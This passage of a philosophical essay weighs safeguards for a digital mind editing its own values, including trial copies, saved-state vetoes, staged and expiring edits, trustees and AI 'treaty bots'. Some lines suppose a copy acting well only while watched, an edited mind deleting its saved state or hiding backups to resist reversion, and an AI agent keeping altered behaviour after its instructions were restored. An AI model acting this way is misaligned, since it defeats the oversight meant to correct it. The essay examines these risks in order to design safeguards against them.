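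The copy may also know that it is on trial. If it wants to protect itself, it has a reason to behave well until Nadia decides to make the same edit. In earlier work on groups of emulated minds, Shulman describes checks that would help, including staged situations and direct observation of a copy's software.

When the trial ends, there are two Nadias, and the edited one wants to go on looking after seeds. Shulman suggests that copies could consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values have drifted. Nadia could give that consent before the copying, but the edited copy might reject it, and she would then be holding another mind to her earlier decision. It would be fairer to plan for the copy to survive, and to count the resources needed to support it as part of what the trial requires.

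### Why the copy's approval may prove nothing

Suppose the copy reports after a year that it has never been happier and that Nadia should join it. People often choose by imagining this sort of verdict. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) begins with a case where this works well, in which Harman reasons that she should stay in and work on her paper because tomorrow she will be glad she did. The same reasoning clearly fails for a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with them.

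The cases are harder when the later gladness is reasonable. If a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby, she will love him and be glad he exists, yet she should probably wait until she is older. If she waits, she will be glad of that too. Harman points out that reasoning from later gladness would then support both having the baby now and waiting. Nadia could test for this problem by editing a second copy to care only about music. If both copies are delighted, their delight cannot help her choose between them.

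A footnote in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring after having them. He had a child, became boring too, and was happy. That happiness would not have persuaded him when he was deciding, and Ullmann-Margalit asks who is supposed to judge whether he chose rightly.

Some arithmetic shows how little approval can be worth. Suppose that Nadia starts out 60 per cent confident that her edit is good, in the sense that she would have chosen it knowing the outcome. If the edited copy is certain to approve whether the edit was good or bad, its approval leaves her chance of being right at

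(0.6 × 1) ÷ (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.6

The result would be the same if the copy approved 95 per cent of both good and bad edits, because the result depends on the difference between the two approval rates.

Now suppose that an unedited Nadia studies the copy's year and approves 90 per cent of good edits and 30 per cent of bad ones. She makes mistakes because a year's results can mislead. If she approves, the chance that the edit is good becomes

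(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.82

If she disapproves, the probability falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.18. She is far from a perfect judge, but her verdict is useful because it depends on how the edit went.

Later approval sometimes has value. Chwang defends the moral force of consent given afterwards. He answers the objection that nostalgia distorts people's view of the past by saying that optimism also distorts their view of the future, so incomplete information can spoil consent at either time. He is right about information, and a later self often has more of it. But his reply doesn't help when the event being judged has produced the approval. Even without an edit to their values, people "sooner or later, accommodate themselves to whatever becomes their permanent situation", as Adam Smith observed in a passage Gilbert and Ebert quote.

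The edited copy can still give Nadia useful evidence. It can tell her how it spends its evenings, which friends it has stopped writing to, and whether it still notices its own mistakes. She can check much of this against records and judge it by her own standards. A complaint would be especially informative, because the edit was supposed to prevent complaints.

### Letting a saved state decide

One possible safeguard that Bostrom and Shulman list is to let earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after observing their effects. Nadia would edit herself and start work. After a year, someone would wake the state she saved before the edit and show it what had happened, and it would decide whether the edit should stand.

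It would also have a weakness, since it has never lived with the new motives. Like Paul's human judging vampires, it may reject a good life because that life looks strange from outside. A copy that has spent a year edited and then reverted, keeping its memories, might help as a third witness because it would have experienced both lives. But with its old values restored, it might find its former devotion to the seeds as embarrassing as an old infatuation. Reversion may also be incomplete, as it was for Tallam's AI agent, which stayed decisive after its cautious instructions came back.

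The procedure depends heavily on who may run the saved state. If the edited Nadia controls it, she may never wake it, or may delete it. If the seed bank's owners control it, they have strong reasons to want her to stay. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies can reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, which an attacker can then use against every copy. The owners could wake ten copies of the saved state, give each a different flattering account of the year, and report only an approval. If the ten verdicts are independent and each copy approves a bad edit 30 per cent of the time, a bad edit will get at least one approval about 97 per cent of the time. That approval would therefore raise Nadia's probability that the edit is good only from 0.6 to about 0.61.

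An independent body should therefore hold the saved state, run it on dates set in advance, choose the evidence by a published rule and keep a record of every run. Neither the edited Nadia nor the owners should be able to pause or delete the saved state before it gives its verdict.

The saved state may also have claims of its own. It isn't thinking or suffering in storage, but once woken it is a person who loves music and had expected to go on living. If a veto gives it Nadia's life back and an approval returns it to storage, it has a strong interest in vetoing even a good edit. It would judge more fairly if its future did not depend on the verdict, for example if it would get a life of its own either way.

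Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information to reconstruct today's most advanced AI systems, in case later generations can revive them and improve their lives. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the budget on this may be reasonable. If that is right for systems whose moral status is doubtful, deleting the saved state of someone like Nadia needs a very good reason. Storing a saved state is cheap, but running it for centuries is expensive, and somebody has to agree to pay for that before the edit.

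A veto is easiest to justify soon after the edit. If it comes after a year, the edited Nadia has known all along that her position is provisional. By three hundred years, she has colleagues and projects unknown to the saved state, and restoring her old motives would destroy most of what she cares about. On Franklin-Hall's principle, the saved state would have no authority over her at either date if her old values had gone completely, so the case for an early veto has to rest on the danger of a mistake and on what she agreed to beforehand. An early verdict also rests on less evidence, so it cannot be the only safeguard.

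### Making the edit in stages

Nadia could reduce her love of music by a tenth at a time and wait a year between steps. Ullmann-Margalit recommends something similar for human decisions. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic offered a job in a country she has never visited can ask to teach there for a term first. Going in stages lets Nadia discover side effects while they are small and she still has most of her old judgement. However, the owners must wait until the last steps to get much assurance, and some employers would hire someone else instead.

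The danger is what Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting, which is making a series of small decisions without seeing that they add up to a big one. She cites psychologists who found that people sometimes end up locked into careers or marriages without ever making a definite decision. Drifting is worse when each step also changes the person who will judge the next one, as in Suber's chain of edits.

An unedited judge can prevent this by comparing each stage with the starting point instead of the previous stage. Nadia should also measure each stage by how much it changes her behaviour, because a small change to her code can be a large change to her values. A commenter in *Superintelligence 22*, an online discussion of a book by Bostrom, makes the similar point that a tumour smaller than Gandhi's toe might completely reverse his pacifism.

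### Edits that expire

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire after a set period, such as twenty years, unless someone reauthorises them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after nineteen years. The essay also suggests measuring the period by the amount of computation done. This matters for digital minds because one that ran a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience twenty thousand years during a twenty-year term.

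Temporary terms can make people more willing to agree. Countries set up Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, under interim agreements. They began negotiating a permanent arrangement five years later, and it came into force four years after that. Forethought thinks the temporary start helped bring in countries other than the United States. By the second agreement, these countries had seen the first one in operation and could judge whether the arrangement served their interests.

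An expiry date would not protect Nadia if she decided on renewal while still edited. She would renew every time, so an edit with a fifty-year term would in effect be permanent. The edit should lapse automatically, and her old motives should return for long enough for her to think before she chooses again. By contrast, a sister in temporary vows decides with whatever doubts she has left, and the savers in Mindanao who renewed their restricted accounts chose with their wants unchanged.

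The edit would also lapse against the edited Nadia's will. As the date approached, she would see her old self as a threat to the seeds and might try to delete the saved state or hide a backup of her new motives. The edit could include a willingness to let the term end. That willingness would be as engineered as her contentment, but it would reopen the question instead of closing it.

The owners of the seed bank give up certainty about what happens after fifty years, but they can prepare by training a successor, which they could not do if Nadia might leave any day. The lapse may also free her in name only, because by then all her friends may be botanists and she may have forgotten how to play anything. Money set aside for a few years of another life would make her choice more real.

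### Narrower edits

An edit can also leave parts of a person unchanged. Nadia could make herself immune to boredom with the seeds but keep her love of music, her loyalty to her friends and her habit of asking whether her life suits her. A mistake would then damage less of her life, and she would have more ways of noticing it. The owners would have to accept that she might still leave for a good enough reason, a possibility they may have wanted to rule out.

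A narrow edit fails if changing one motive also changes others. Surgeons who destroyed brain tissue to end heroin craving sometimes weakened other desires as well. Nadia's immunity to boredom could similarly spread until nothing bored her, not even a dull and lonely life.

A digital mind could also limit the scope of an edit by copying itself, so that an edited Nadia works at the seed bank while an unedited one goes on playing quartets. This is a good hedge if she cares mainly about whether both things get done. But it doesn't make the edit any safer for the copy who undergoes it. She is a whole person, and if the edit was a mistake, it helps her little that the other copy still plays.

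### Release held by a trustee

Nadia could give a trustee the power to end the edit. The trustee could respond to unforeseen events, such as the death of the seeds or a discovery that made them unnecessary. The owners would lose little assurance if the trustee were slow to act and hard to influence, so this arrangement would suit them better than an early expiry date.

Nuns and patients have to ask for their release, but the edited Nadia never will, so her trustee must review the edit on fixed dates. The trustee needs a rule for deciding, or the review will just replace Nadia's values with the trustee's. A reasonable rule is to ask what the unedited Nadia would have chosen if she had known the facts, and the saved state can help the trustee work that out.

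Over five hundred years, a trustee may go bankrupt, fall under the owners' influence or develop strange views. Even a good trustee has a great deal of power over her, much as a kind master has over a contented slave. Dividing the power among several trustees would make abuse harder, but it might also delay release indefinitely.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that an AI could act as an enforcer of this kind, which they call a treaty bot. Two parties who do not trust each other could build it together and inspect how it works. If one party is less skilled, that party could design the bot and let the other inspect it, since the more skilled party could more easily hide something in its own design. An AI trustee might follow its instructions for much longer than a human institution would, but this is an advantage only if the instructions were good, so someone should be able to correct them.

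These safeguards work best together. The most defensible version of Nadia's edit would be narrow, start in stages, expire after a few decades and leave her saved state with an independent trustee. The owners would still get most of the assurance they want. They would lose only the promise that she will stay even if her informed earlier self would have wanted her to leave, and they have a weak claim to that.

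### When waiting closes off an agreement

Bostrom and Shulman advise against early permanent choices so that the long-term future can depend on the outcome of careful reflection. An error in such a choice could last a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve stored values for millions or even billions of years with almost no chance of accidental change.

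But people who wait can also lose the chance to commit. A homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements about a world with very advanced AI can likewise be made only before anyone knows who will do well.

Its main example is a race between the United States and China. Suppose that the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and that each country values every tenfold increase equally. Winning is then worth 4 to each country and losing is worth 0, since 10,000 is 10⁴ and 1 is 10⁰. At even odds, the race is worth 2 to each, as much as a guaranteed 100 units. If they agreed to share equally, each would get 5,000 units.

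The two countries need only 200 units between them to be as well off as if they raced, so the agreement creates a surplus of 9,800 units, or 98 per cent of the total. If one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the surplus falls to 60.2 per cent. At a 95 per cent chance it is 36.9 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 8.8 per cent. A deal is still possible then, but the leader will demand at least 91 per cent of the resources.

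Two countries that start with even odds and wait until one is a 90 per cent favourite will therefore lose more than a third of the surplus. Forethought shows that, more generally, both sides should expect the surplus to shrink as they wait. New information may move the odds either way, but a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards them would increase it.

Expiry dates do not work well here. Once a twenty-year agreement ended, the stronger country could demand better terms, so each country would spend the twenty years trying to become the stronger one. Forethought acknowledges this problem but notes that a provision for review after thirty years may have made the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 possible. Antarctica was a favourable case because nobody expected to become powerful enough in thirty years to take all of it.

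The numbers depend on the strong assumptions that both sides agree on the odds and are very averse to losing. A country that valued every unit equally would think the even gamble worth about 5,000 and gain nothing by sharing. Somebody also has to enforce the agreement against a winner who no longer needs it, and Forethought is only cautiously hopeful that anyone could. It suggests that AI systems might enforce it, for example by controlling a jointly built military force.

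Forethought also worries that people will agree to things before they are wise enough to do so. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for trivial sums. Forethought therefore proposes tests of understanding, a cap of perhaps 10 per cent on how much of their future resources people can stake, and a way to void agreements that were unwise given what the parties could have known at the time. This last proposal resembles Rabbi Akiva's test for vows, and would likewise have to separate real mistakes from regret at having lost.

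This is a good argument for making some agreements early, and even for making them hard to leave, but a much weaker one for making permanent value edits early. Early agreements are valuable because nobody knows yet who will end up better off, whereas people usually choose values better when they know more. Forethought itself suggests that early agreements should settle only who owns what, leaving people free to decide later how to use it.

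An edit might still be tempting where no court or treaty bot could enforce a bargain, because a mind that no longer wants to cheat needs no policing. Even then, the edit would only have to remove the wish to break that one bargain. Nadia and an emulated violinist could agree to share whatever they earn over the next five hundred years. They would have to agree before either knew whose skills would be in demand, but both could go on changing their minds about music, seeds and what to do with the money.
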